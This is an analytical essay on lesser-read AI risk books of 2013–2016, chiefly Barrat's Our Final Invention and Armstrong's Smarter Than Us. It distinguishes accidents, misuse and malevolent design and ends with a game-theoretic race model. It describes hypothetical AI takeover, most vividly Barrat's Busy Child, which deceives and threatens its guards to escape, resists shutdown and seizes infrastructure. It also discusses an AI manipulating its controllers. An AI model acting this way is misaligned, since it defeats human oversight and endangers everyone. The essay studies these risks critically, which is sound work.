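# Malevolent AI and human misuse in the lesser-read AI risk books of 2013–2016

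## The books and the difference between accident, misuse and malevolent design

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks for which people normally need intelligence, such as recognising a face or understanding a sentence. Between 2013 and 2016 several authors published books about where the technology might lead. Much of their writing concerned two kinds of AI that did not yet exist: artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task.

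The best known of these books is Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a New York Times bestseller published by Oxford University Press. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, mainly asked how people could keep control of a machine much cleverer than themselves. Other writers of those years reached fewer readers, and some of them also worried that a person might build an AI to do harm or use an existing one to do harm.

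### Eight authors, 2013 to 2016

The first of these books was James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013). Barrat, a technology journalist and documentary filmmaker, told the story through profiles of people who build AI and people who fear it. Macmillan sold the book to general readers, and it received favorable attention from the press. The Washington Post recommended it to anyone who planned to read just one book on frightening technology, The New Yorker said it made a strong case for being at least a little worried, and the Huffington Post named it a "Definitive Tech Book of the Year".

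Stuart Armstrong was a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. He wrote *Smarter Than Us* (2014) at the request of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the theory of superintelligence. MIRI put the whole text online and let readers pay what they liked, or nothing, for the digital edition. The book is meant for newcomers and takes an evening to read. One German-speaking reader on the book-review site Goodreads called it an entertaining sixty-page appeal for donations.

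Five more books followed in 2015. Basic Books published *Rise of the Robots* (2015) by Martin Ford in May. Ford, the founder of a Silicon Valley software company, wrote for general readers about the loss of jobs to machines. The World Economic Forum's *Will we see a ‘rise of the robots’?* (2015) reported that the book had won the Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year award.

Roman Yampolskiy's *Artificial Superintelligence*, published by CRC Press in June 2015, was written for a much narrower audience. Routledge's catalogue lists its intended readers as AI researchers and students, computer security researchers, futurists and philosophers. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville with a background in digital forensics and biometrics. The book's ten chapters start with a theory of which problems are as hard as AI itself and include a long discussion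 of how to confine a dangerous program. None of the chapter titles refers to people who build AI to hurt others, a subject Yampolskiy took up in papers the following year.

Calum Chace spent thirty years in business as a marketer, strategy consultant and chief executive, and wrote a novel about the first conscious machine, before *Surviving AI* (2015) came out under the imprint Three Cs. He meant the 2015 book for both newcomers and people who already knew the debate. Jerry Kaplan, who co-founded four Silicon Valley start-ups and held a fellowship at Stanford, wrote *Humans Need Not Apply* (2015, Yale University Press) for business leaders and policy makers. Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, wrote *The Technological Singularity* (2015) for MIT Press's series of introductions. The singularity is the hypothetical moment when machines or artificially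 enhanced minds overtake ordinary people.

The last of the eight is Phil Torres, now Émile P. Torres, who was then an independent scholar of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects). Goodreads dates Torres's *The End* to October 2015, but Open Library lists the edition from its publisher, Pitchstone, as *The end* (2016). The book covers religious prophecy, asteroids, pandemics and climate change, and one of its fourteen chapters, "Our Children Might Kill Us", is about AI. In Mountain Beltway's *The End, by Phil Torres* (2019), a geology teacher who had invited Torres to speak to a class called the book an approachable survey.

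### How many people read them

Sales figures for most of these books are hard to find, so Goodreads ratings serve as a rough substitute. Each total below is the number of ratings, from one star to five, that a book had on the date shown.

| Book | Ratings | Written reviews | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (for comparison) | 21,628 | 2,052 | 19 August 2026 |
| Ford, *Rise of the Robots* | 9,549 | 858 | 29 January 2026 |
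| Barrat, *Our Final Invention* | 3,927 | 479 | 24 February 2026 |
| Kaplan, *Humans Need Not Apply* | 1,257 | 150 | 22 February 2026 |
| Chace, *Surviving AI* | 606 | 64 | 5 September 2025 |
| Shanahan, *The Technological Singularity* | 590 | 71 | 24 February 2026 |
| Armstrong, *Smarter Than Us* | 395 | 33 | 15 September 2025 |
| Torres, *The End* | 53 | 10 | 16 February 2026 |
| Yampolskiy, *Artificial Superintelligence* | 20 | 2 | 22 May 2026 |

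The dates are almost a year apart, which matters little for gaps this large. On 18 May 2026, Goodreads showed 21,213 ratings for *Superintelligence*, more than five times the 3,932 for *Our Final Invention*. The same list showed 27,676 for *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, and 5,016 for *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Those two are among the famous books on AI risk, yet Barrat's total is not far below Russell's and Ford's is nearly double it. "Lesser-read" fairly describes Yampolskiy's and Torres's books. It fits Barrat's mainly in comparison with Bostrom's and Tegmark's, and it hardly fits Ford's.

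Ratings also miss everyone who reads a book without rating it. They therefore probably understate the readership of Armstrong, whose text anyone could download for free, and of Yampolskiy, whose most likely readers had access to a university library. The totals are from 2025 and 2026, so they don't show how many people had read a book by 2016.

Yampolskiy, at any rate, had no illusions. In a footnote to Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) he refers to "my average-selling book". (His co-author, one M. S. Spellchecker of the Microsoft Corporation, is presumably a joke too.)

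### Three ways for a medical AI to injure a patient

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to diagnose patients and choose their treatment, and a patient comes to harm.

An **accident** is harm that neither the builder nor the user intended, as when a system misreads a scan and recommends the wrong drug. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker predicted that AI doctors would misdiagnose some patients in ways that a human doctor would not. One cause of accidents is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. For example, if the makers reward the system for short hospital stays, it may learn to send sick people home. Many accidents have other causes, such as a bug or a bad photograph.

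It may be **misuse**, in which someone deliberately does harm with a system that was not built for it. For example, a criminal gains control of the hospital's system and directs it against a particular patient. The designers did their work properly and the software functions as they planned, so the harm comes from the person now giving the orders.

**Malevolent design** means building an AI system in order to do harm. For example, someone might build a system that passes for a medical AI but is meant from the start to injure the people it treats.

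The patient may receive the same wrong drug in every case, so the injury alone does not show whether the cause was accident, misuse or malevolent design. That depends on who intended what, and when. The word "malevolent" can also mislead a little, because it suggests hatred. The definition also covers a person who builds a weapon to do harm for a cause he thinks is just.

Real events do not always fit neatly into these categories. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker compiled a timeline of AI failures and left out any that came from hacking or other intentional causes, so in principle it is a list of accidents. It includes the early-warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack in 1983, the factory robot that grabbed and killed a man in 2015, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became abusive on Twitter in 2016. Tay is an awkward entry because some Twitter users had deliberately taught it abuse,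 which makes the episode an accident on Microsoft's part but misuse on theirs.

### The accident argument

The dominant argument of the period is about accidents. A computer program pursues the goal its makers write down, and people are bad at writing down what they want. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker cite a bicycle-riding program that circled its target, a game-playing program that paused the game to avoid losing, and a football program that touched the ball repeatedly to collect credit for possession. Each pursued something close to what its makers intended, and nobody was hurt because the programs could do so little. A superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal would be better at pursuing it than people would be at stopping it. It would also have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it could not achieve its goal while off. The publisher of Barrat's book writes of "survival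 drives much like our own". According to the description of Armstrong's book, if people wrongly define even one element of their values, such as consciousness, they may get roughly 0% of the value they hoped for instead of 99%. After such a failure, there might be nobody left to correct the mistake.

In a September 2015 Goodreads review of Armstrong, a reader named Daniel objected that a superintelligence ought to be better than anyone at understanding vague instructions, since the smarter of two people hired for a job usually works out what you really want more reliably. He also wrote that the AI must "want" to do what people ask, which answers much of his own objection. The disagreement is about this second condition, because a machine might understand perfectly well what its makers meant and still act on the goal they actually gave it, as a clever tax lawyer understands the purpose of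 a law while working around its wording. Nobody had yet built the systems that could show whether training would produce such a gap between understanding and action in practice.

### What obedience would fix

Suppose engineers close the gap and the hospital gets an obedient AI, one that reliably does whatever its controller wants. The doctors want their patients to get well, so the AI no longer sends sick people home to improve its score. A few accidents still happen, because a doctor who is wrong about the illness will have the AI deliver the wrong treatment. But the AI no longer adds wrong goals of its own, which was the danger in the accident argument.

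Once the criminal has control, he is better off than before, because the system obeys him as reliably as it obeyed the doctors and no longer makes the mistakes that might have saved his victim. The builder who wanted to injure people from the start also needed an obedient system. Having the AI accept orders only from hospital staff can help against an outsider, but not against a staff member who intends murder or a builder who controls the restriction.

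This is why Yampolskiy and Spellchecker insisted that a safety mechanism is not functional if it cannot resist attacks by malevolent people. They also compared AGI safety to what they called the Safe Human Problem, making sure that a particular human is safe. Both cases involve an agent of at least human intelligence that can act on its surroundings. They observed that after thousands of years of law, religion, education and punishment, people still kill and steal, usually in proportion to what they can get away with. They used the comparison to cast doubt on whether anyone could make AGI fully safe. If an AI is obedient, its safety also depends on solving the Safe Human Problem for the person who controls it.

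They went further and called an AI "made malevolent on purpose" the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because a harmful project can have every ordinary engineering fault as well as doing the damage its builder planned. That is a sensible argument about how bad such a system could be, but it isn't evidence of how often anyone would build one. Their timeline doesn't provide that evidence either, since they had excluded intentional harm from it.

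### Four questions

An author who warns that AI could be catastrophic may mean any of these cases, sometimes several in one chapter. Four questions help to tell the cases apart.

1. **Who does the harm?** It may be a machine acting against everyone's wishes, a person using someone else's machine, or the builder. Where it is a person, it matters a good deal whether the author means a lone criminal, a company or a government.
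2. **Does the AI obey?** Some disasters happen because the AI fails to do what its controller wants. Others happen because it succeeds, and better control makes those worse.
3. **What is the harm?** Barrat and Torres write about human extinction, Ford about unemployment. Kaplan, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Humans Need Not Apply*, asks whether robots will work for society or for "a small cadre of the super-rich". His question borders on power concentration, in which a person or small group gains control over others that nobody can any longer check, though great wealth does not always bring that kind of control.
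4. **What remedy does the author offer?** Better ways of specifying goals bear on accidents, and security against intruders bears on misuse. Neither restrains a builder who means to do harm and has no wish to install the safeguards. Against him an author has to propose something else, such as laws, surveillance, limits on who may have the technology, or other machines to defend against his.

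## Reporting and interviews in Our Final Invention (2013)

James Barrat came to AI as a reporter and investigated its dangers mainly by interviewing the people who build it. In 2000 he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke for a television film about *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Kurzweil and Brooks expected intelligent machines to be good for people, but Clarke expected people to compete with them for survival and lose. Barrat recalled in Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?* that Clarke's view went against everything he had thought about AI. He began interviewing experts as a result, and published *Our Final Invention* in 2013.

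### What an interview can establish

Barrat's research on I. J. Good is typical of his method. Good was a British statistician and wartime codebreaker who described the "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and so on. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the seventh chapter, Barrat drives to Blacksburg, Virginia, where Good had recently died at ninety-two. He eats at the steakhouse where Good and a colleague had met every Saturday, and stands in Good's yard with Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for thirty years. Good had written in 1965 that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early, but Pendleton remembered that he later changed his mind. In the opening chapter,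 Barrat reports that Good came to regard superintelligence itself as humanity's greatest threat.

That finding was worth a long drive, but it only concerns what Good believed. Neither Pendleton nor anyone else Barrat met could know whether machines would improve themselves in this way.

Interviews are much better evidence of what researchers paid attention to. The columnist Matt Miller wrote that Barrat had talked with dozens of people in the field and found that everyone knew about the risk of runaway AI but no one spent any time on it. Barrat blamed normalcy bias, the habit of assuming something awful won't happen because it hasn't happened yet. Many researchers told him they would simply build machines that shared human values, but when he pressed them, most admitted that this was wishful thinking.

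Barrat's choice of interviewees matters more on the question of when AGI would arrive. Seth Baum, who reviewed the book for Scientific American, pointed out that AGI was a small branch of AI and that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of a machine takeover. Barrat spent much of his time with AGI researchers and people worried about their work. Near the end of the book, he wrote that the longer he spent among AGI's makers, the sooner he expected it to arrive. That remark irritated Gareth John (2016), a self-described layman who wrote the critical review *James Barrat’s “Our Final Invention”*.

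Interviews are also less useful for studying deliberate harm, because spies and criminals, unlike AI researchers, seldom talk to reporters. To cover them, Barrat had to rely on known cases and on information about who was paying for what.

### The Busy Child

The book opens with an invented scenario in which scientists run an AI called the Busy Child on a supercomputer. It rewrites its own program every few minutes and becomes 3 percent more intelligent each time. The scientists disconnect it from the internet as a precaution. Within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human and is trying to escape, so that it can get more resources and nobody can switch it off. It may try promises, threats or playing dead to get past its guards. Once it escapes, it takes over power and water systems, and finally its microscopic self-copying machines turn the matter of the Earth, including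 people, into things it can use.

The timetable's arithmetic works. A 3 percent gain, compounded about 234 times, gives a thousandfold increase, which fits into two days if each rewrite takes about twelve minutes. But this assumes that the next 3 percent never gets harder to find. If each rewrite instead added 3 percent of the *original* intelligence, 234 rewrites would make the AI only about eight times as intelligent. Another number in the chapter is wrong, at least in the version released ahead of publication. Barrat has the self-copying machines double every minute and a half and exceed 68 billion after ten hours, but at that rate they would need only fifty-four minutes.

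Barrat makes the Busy Child indifferent rather than malicious. It bears "no ill will toward humans nor love", and he calls it an anthropomorphic fallacy to expect a homicidal machine such as HAL or Skynet. He asks at one point what such a mind could devise "with the intention to harm us", but the plot doesn't depend on any such intention. Nobody in the story wants people to die, so their deaths are an accident caused by misalignment.

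Barrat does address human hostility, in a fable. He asks the reader to imagine being held prisoner by mice whose rival is the cat nation. A clever prisoner would tell the mice that the cats are building a superintelligence too, and would offer protection in return for freedom. Barrat adds that the mice may have started their own project to rid themselves of the cats "once and for all". In human terms, this is a government building a superintelligence to wipe out another people, which would be malevolent design on the largest scale, but Barrat gives the idea only half a sentence. He writes that whoever controls a superintelligence controls the world, then doubts in the next line that anyone can control it. After that, the hostile government matters only because the machine can exploit its fears.

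### Soldiers, spies and companies

Outside the scenario, Barrat says much more about people, starting with who funds AI research. Many AI researchers worked on contracts from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Ronald Bailey, in his Reason review *Is Skynet Inevitable?*, concluded from the book that much of DARPA's research aimed at weaponized AI. Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that the contracts also kept researchers quiet, because they didn't want to raise issues they considered political.

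Barrat's example from intelligence work was the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. In his account, it developed powerful data-mining tools and then used them on the phone records and email of millions of people, although its job was to protect the Constitution. His word for this was "abused", which anyone who thought the surveillance lawful would reject. Either way, the tools worked as the NSA intended, so a better method of controlling software would not have helped the people whose email it collected.

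Companies worried Barrat for different reasons. He said they were competing to build a virtual human brain for the price of a computer, and that a buyer could set thousands of them to work on cancer research or weapons. Google and IBM would not want to share their secrets with competitors or the public. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a review essay for the US Air Force's *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Allison Berke (2016) wrote that Barrat drew "sinister conclusions" from this secrecy. His conclusions go further than the evidence, because a company with an ordinary trade secret behaves in much the same way. But outsiders can't check whether a company's secret is ordinary or sinister.

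Barrat's most concrete example is battlefield robots. He wrote that semiautonomous drones already killed dozens of people a year and that fifty-six countries had battlefield robots or were developing them. That count includes battlefield robots of any kind, so it doesn't show how many governments wanted machines that kill without a human decision. He thought development was heading toward such machines, and that rich countries would get them first and use them on soldiers from poor ones. Supporters of autonomous weapons argued that a robot would aim better than a frightened soldier and wouldn't lose its temper. Barrat answered that drones had a miserable record of killing civilians, but people were operating those drones, so supporters could have cited the same record for their side. His stronger answer was that when an autonomous robot kills the wrong person, it is unclear whether its maker,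 its user or nobody is to blame.

Barrat gives a smaller example involving crime when he discusses Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. He points out that a murderer could get around this law by ordering a robot to put poison in a man's shampoo, provided the robot didn't know the substance was poisonous.

### Stuxnet

Barrat wrote the book while computer attacks were becoming a regular subject of world politics. In *The Hacked World Order*, Adam Segal (2016) dates "Year Zero" of the battle over cyberspace to roughly June 2012–June 2013, just before Barrat's book came out. Criminals had started earlier; in 2007, for instance, hackers stole the card details of at least 45 million shoppers at two American store chains.

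Barrat was most interested in the Stuxnet attack. Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and it damaged the centrifuges enriching uranium for Iran's nuclear program. Ralph Langner, a security specialist who analysed it, calls it the first true cyber weapon. He traces it to 2007, when an unidentified person submitted a sample to the virus-checking service VirusTotal and no antivirus company recognised it. The disruption in Iran became known in 2010.

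Barrat covers Stuxnet in "The Cyber Ecosystem", the last chapter but one, which takes up 21 of the book's 268 pages. The geology teacher who later reviewed Torres summarised it in Mountain Beltway's *Our Final Invention, by James Barrat*. On this account American and Israeli intelligence made the worm, which probably delayed Iran by a couple of years, and copies were now for sale on the black market. Barrat drew three lessons:

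1. Software can break physical machinery.
2. Stuxnet looked for the centrifuges and left other equipment alone, but someone could swap that target for another, such as the electricity grid.
3. Its makers did a poor job of controlling it, and they were up against mere humans.

He then described what a long power cut would do to the United States. Petrol pumps need electricity, so the trucks would stop, the shops would run out of food and people would starve.

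The first lesson is clearly right, since the centrifuges broke, but the second is only partly right. Stuxnet's makers had to know one set of machines in detail, and a criminal who buys a copy doesn't get the same knowledge of a power station. The original was also the work of two rich states against a weaker one, and it achieved only a delay, which is weak evidence that a small group could do the same to a superpower. But in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner saw the worm as the outline of an attack method that people could learn in school and that could "ultimately be implemented in algorithms". If he was right, more capable software would supply some of the knowledge the criminal lacks. This is the best version of Barrat's inference, and the AI-assisted cyberattacks of 2025 and 2026 test it better than anything available in 2013.

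The third lesson confuses control over who has a program with control over what the program does. Stuxnet's makers lost only the first kind. The program spread, and ignored most of the machines it reached, because they had designed it to. It was not even AI in the usual sense, though Yampolskiy would later write of "hazardous intelligent software" that might be. Stuxnet is therefore good evidence that other people can get copies of a weapon made of code, but almost no evidence about whether a superintelligence would escape everyone's control.

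### A danger in itself, or a road to a worse one?

When Smithsonian magazine asked Barrat what was new in his thinking, he answered that people would misuse AI on the way to human-level intelligence, and that the years before it would bring mistakes and "criminal applications". The surveillance, the killer robots and the power cut all belong to those years. None of them needs a machine with plans of its own, but Barrat clearly worries about them anyway.

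Barrat focuses less on human culprits when he discusses what happens after AGI. He told the magazine that the low point of his research was realising that the best AI would go into weapons, and that "those weapons eventually will turn against us", including the people who built them.

If nobody can control a superintelligence, it is not obvious why it should matter whether a humane government or a murderous one builds it first. Berke gives the most likely answer when she describes Barrat as asking who will want to build AI and what their motives reveal about the goals they will program into it. His Busy Child goes to great lengths to fulfil whatever goal it starts with, so a machine built to kill enemies might go on killing after it had stopped taking orders about who the enemies were. The builder's intentions would then still matter after the builder lost control, and malevolent design would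 make that loss worse. But this assumes the builder can specify the murderous goal correctly, and the accident argument rests on how hard it is to specify any goal correctly. A murderous goal may be easier to specify than a kind one, but Barrat would need to show that.

Barrat did see one danger from people after AGI. Kurzweil hoped that people would merge with their machines, making superintelligence partly human and therefore safe. Barrat replied that people aren't reliably safe to begin with. They have a biological basis for aggression that machines lack, he argued, and superintelligence could be an "aggression multiplier".

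### His remedies

In the same interview Barrat proposed a partnership between governments and companies, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, where AI makers would share ideas about security. He also wanted a meeting modelled on the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, where biologists who had paused recombinant DNA research agreed on safety rules. He was interested in computer scientist Steve Omohundro's "scaffolding" plan, in which people would prove one generation of AI safe and then use it to help build the next. Reason adds a proposal for AI components that expire by default, so that any runaway improvement would be short-lived.

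Nearly all of this protects against accidents. The biologists at Asilomar kept to the rules because they all wanted to avoid contaminating the world with their experiments. A proof of safety is useful to a builder who wants a safe machine. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons, and similar inspections for AI would bear directly on misuse, but Barrat described a place for sharing ideas. He acknowledged that the Pentagon's unwillingness to open its laboratories to China or Israel would be an obstacle.

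Barrat was not confident about the technical remedies either. John quotes him as saying that the idea of permanently safe goals "just seems wishful". Yet a January 2014 review on the blog Quicksilber quotes another passage in which survival may depend on building friendliness and something like consciousness into AGI. The two views are compatible, but bleak together, because survival may depend on remedies Barrat was not confident would work.

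### What the reviewers objected to

Most reviewers liked the book. Barrat's publisher quotes a line from Singularity Hub telling readers to skip coffee that week because the book would keep them awake, but the line offers little beyond praise. Baum also reviewed the book favorably and disclosed ties that might have influenced him. He knew Barrat, the book cited his research, and he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI, which features heavily in it.

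Baum complained that Barrat had spent only about half a chapter on what anyone could do. That is a fair count, and Barrat more or less conceded the point when he named "solutions" as the question his book left unanswered. But few people in 2013 would have read a book of solutions to a problem they had never heard of. Baum suggested harnessing the economic and military pressures behind AI, which he thought possible because it is in no one's interest for humanity to be destroyed. This reasoning applies better to extinction than to misuse, since a government can win a war or a gang can rob a bank while most of humanity survives.

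Bailey called the book terrific and noted without regret that it made no grand proposals for regulation. He agreed with Barrat that giving up whole fields of research wasn't feasible, because a ban would only drive the work out of sight, to "rogue regimes and criminal organizations". The best reply is that a ban can be worth having even if some people evade it. Barrat's Busy Child runs on a machine the size of the largest supercomputers of 2013, which criminal gangs didn't own. Some of the regimes could have built one, though, so the reply answers only Bailey's worry about criminals.

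The Quicksilber reviewer found Barrat more convincing on the danger of superintelligence than on its timing. He objected that a computer simulating a brain need not think, any more than a computer simulating a storm gets wet, and he doubted that a machine without consciousness could plot against anyone. But he accepted that an unconscious program could do a lot of damage by relentlessly pursuing a bad objective. The Busy Child does only this, and a person who wants to use AI as a weapon has even less need for it to be conscious.

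Berke wished that Barrat, Kurzweil and Bostrom had looked at earlier fears about technology that never came true. She wrote that people had predicted catastrophe from nuclear weapons, but that deliberate cooperation, safeguards and technical limits had averted it. Barrat could fairly answer that he was calling for such cooperation. He used the nuclear comparison himself, saying that AI was where nuclear technology had been in the 1930s, before most people could imagine the bomb.

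John, the harshest critic, called the book a "rhetorical tract" posing as an investigation. He collected a page of quotations in which Barrat takes disaster more or less for granted, including one that allows for survival "by some fluke". The charge of one-sidedness is fair to the book's tone but weakens its reporting less, because a biased author can still be right about who DARPA funds, and John agreed that AI could be disastrous. He also adopted Barrat's point that reckless states, organised crime and perhaps basement hackers would carry on if everyone else stopped.

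### The Intelligence Explosion (2025)

Barrat returned to the subject with *The intelligence explosion* (2025), written after chatbots had made AI a common topic. None of its thirteen chapter titles mentions war or cyberattacks. One includes the words "unreliable, unpredictable, and illegal", but they seem to describe the AI systems rather than people who use them to do harm. Three others include the phrase "intelligence explosion", and one is "The alignment problem".

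The descriptions of the book suggest the same. Kirkus Reviews' *The Intelligence Explosion* describes AI systems improving themselves and escaping human control while technology companies compete. Barrat's own summary, *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, is about keeping "our grip on the reins". Publishers Weekly's *The Intelligence Explosion* does mention misuse, listing propaganda among AI's existing problems, alongside bias and companies' inability to fully control their own systems. Because some chapter titles are jokey, such as "The worst gets worser", the book may cover misuse more than its contents page suggests. But judging by the titles and descriptions, misuse did not become more prominent between the two books, and the main concern is still a machine that escapes its makers.

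## Thought experiments and a model of rivalry from the author of Smarter Than Us (2014)

Stuart Armstrong worked mostly from invented cases and deduction, whereas Barrat asked people what they were building. One commenter on MIRI's announcement of Armstrong's book, *Smarter Than Us is out*, described the book as "the usual arguments" plus a short story about a battle between a Terminator and a true AI. Another had spent years asking MIRI for introductions of 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 words, and welcomed Armstrong's as the short book in that series. The book is therefore a fair sample of what people around MIRI thought a newcomer should hear first.

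### A Terminator and a laptop

In the films, the Terminator is a killer robot that serves Skynet, an AI at war with humanity. In the story that opens Armstrong's book, it confronts another AI running on a laptop. The laptop AI offers to help Skynet take over the world. The robot could destroy the laptop, but it trusts the AI because of its code.

Armstrong used the Terminator to argue that people fear the wrong machine. In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *Smarter Than Us Quotes*, he calls the robot "nothing but an armed and armored bear", and humans overcame bears through intelligence long ago. Armstrong (2014), in *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, made the same point with chimpanzees, whose brains are not much smaller than ours but whose population is a few hundred thousand, compared with several billion humans.

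The story is also a case of attempted misuse, since Skynet's side did not build the laptop AI and wants to use it against humanity. Reading the AI's code may not tell the robot everything it needs to know. Even if the code proved that the AI never lies, the AI could still choose which truths to tell, or take over the world first and then give its new master excellent advice. To rule that out, the robot, or even a well-meaning user, would have to work out everything the AI might do, and anyone who could do that would hardly need the AI's help.

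The story is invented, so it can't show that a hostile user would fail. The danger to Skynet also depends on the laptop AI having aims of its own. If the AI were obedient, Skynet would gain a powerful assistant, and the robot would be right to trust the AI.

### Saying exactly what you want

The book's argument starts with how an AI could gain power. Armstrong considered social ability, technological development and economic ability. He thought an AI that reached the human level in any one of them would probably soon become superhuman at it, and would then quickly come to dominate the world.

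It then becomes the accident argument, in which people give such an AI a slightly wrong goal. Armstrong thought people were very poor at programming because their brains are built to understand other people. Even the best software, he wrote, has about one error in every ten thousand lines, or a hundred in a million-line program. Most such errors are harmless in a word processor, but a single omission in an AI's goals might do harm.

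To write an AI's goals correctly, programmers would have to define every ambiguous term and settle every borderline case for a mind with no human background. Armstrong concluded that "we need to solve nearly all of moral philosophy" to program a safe AI. He also thought that an AI might change people's preferences to reach its goal. For example, if a government told an AI to make citizens content, the AI might change the citizens because they were easier to change than the government.

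The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel praised the book's clarity in H+ Magazine but called some of its core ideas highly unrealistic and doubted that analytic philosophy was likely to save the world. Armstrong's reply, quoted in *Smarter Than Us is out*, was more modest than the book. He expected philosophy to break the problem into parts, solve some of them wholly or partly, and show where the remaining holes were. He wanted the partial solutions to be general enough to add easily to any AI design. That is a reasonable defence against Goertzel, but a tyrant could also add these solutions to his own AI.

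### Who has control

Several passages on Goodreads concern who would control the AI. In one, Armstrong predicts that if a computer gains even one of the three skills, the world will be dominated by "AIs or AI-empowered humans". The second group could include people who rule through machines that obey them. Elsewhere he puts "control" in quotation marks, because an AI that can predict its controllers' every move could work hard to manipulate them. He also expects people to hand over more and more decisions until they are "out of the loop for all but a few key decisions". If a dictator made those few decisions, they could still matter a great deal.

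None of the fourteen quotations describes a person who sets out to do harm, but they are readers' favourite passages and so are weak evidence of what the book leaves out. In its announcement, MIRI asks whether "we" can instruct AIs to steer the future as "we" desire, and points out that philosophers have never agreed on an ideal world. People who disagree about the ideal world may also disagree about who should give the instructions.

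### The tyrant's specification problem

If Armstrong was right about how hard it is to specify a goal, a tyrant has much the same problem as a benefactor. A dictator who told a superintelligence to keep him in power for as long as possible might end up sealed in a bunker, unconscious and on life support, with his title intact, because he hadn't said he wanted to be awake. He would also want subjects who were alive and who admired him without being drugged, and each of these wishes has borderline cases. To get the tyranny he wants, he would have to explain human life to the machine in nearly as much detail as a kind ruler would.

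This gives people some protection from deliberate tyranny, but only because the attempt would probably ruin the tyrant along with everybody else. It gives no protection from someone who wants everybody dead. Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, argued that an extremely intelligent AI would be driven to construct a world without people or without anything meaningful in human existence, unless its motivations covered human survival and value in exhaustive detail. On that view, someone who wanted human extinction would not need to make it the AI's goal, because a superintelligence with carelessly specified goals could cause it anyway.

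Barrat left open whether a murderous goal is easier to specify than a kind one. Armstrong's argument suggests that the answer depends on who is supposed to survive. A government that wants to exterminate one people and keep its own alive and flourishing still has to describe flourishing, which is the hard part.

The tyrant may also have an easier way to succeed. The argument so far applies if he writes down a goal once and the AI pursues it without further instruction. But he might be content with an AI that does one limited task, reports back and waits. He could have it identify the organisers of a protest from phone records, then decide for himself what to do with them. Because he would supply the aims and correct mistakes along the way, the AI would not need a theory of what makes a life worth living, or even of what makes a tyranny enjoyable.

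Some of the safety research Armstrong favored was meant to limit AI in roughly this way. *12 Risks* mentions "reduced impact" AI, meant to have little effect beyond its task, and "Oracle AI", which usually means an AI that only answers questions. Both were attempts to keep an AI from seriously harming humanity. An oracle that stays confined and answers truthfully would prevent many accidents, but it would also give truthful answers to people who would misuse them, such as a secret policeman.

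So the tyrant's difficulty protects other people only if limited obedience is about as hard to achieve as good values. It may be easier, because a single task has fewer borderline cases than a whole future, and a user can check some results before giving the next order. Pamlin and Armstrong allowed that "partial friendliness" might be enough to control AIs in certain circumstances. But every action has side effects, so someone still has to define which ones count as a large impact, and a superintelligence might manipulate the person giving the orders. Those objections are strongest for a machine much cleverer than its user. With a weaker system, a tyrant could have useful obedience long before anybody had solved moral philosophy.

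### A race in which nobody wants a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which Armstrong wrote with Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes a different danger posed by people, in which rivals who all want a safe AI end up building an unsafe one. Bostrom discussed competing projects again in *Superintelligence* (2014).

The paper uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

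A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*, where *s* is now the leader's. If it goes just below that, it can expect a payoff of about *s* − *D*, because its own success is worth 1 and a disaster is worth nothing. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the second team can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as

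*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, capped at 1. The table shows the result for a lead of 0.2. In each row, the second team would gain nothing by overtaking, so the leader doesn't need to cut its precautions any further.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Second team's payoff if it overtakes | Second team's payoff if it doesn't | Risk of disaster |
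|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |

In all three rows, the leader is equally far ahead and doesn't want a disaster. Only the teams' dislike of each other's success changes, and that raises the risk from zero to four in five.

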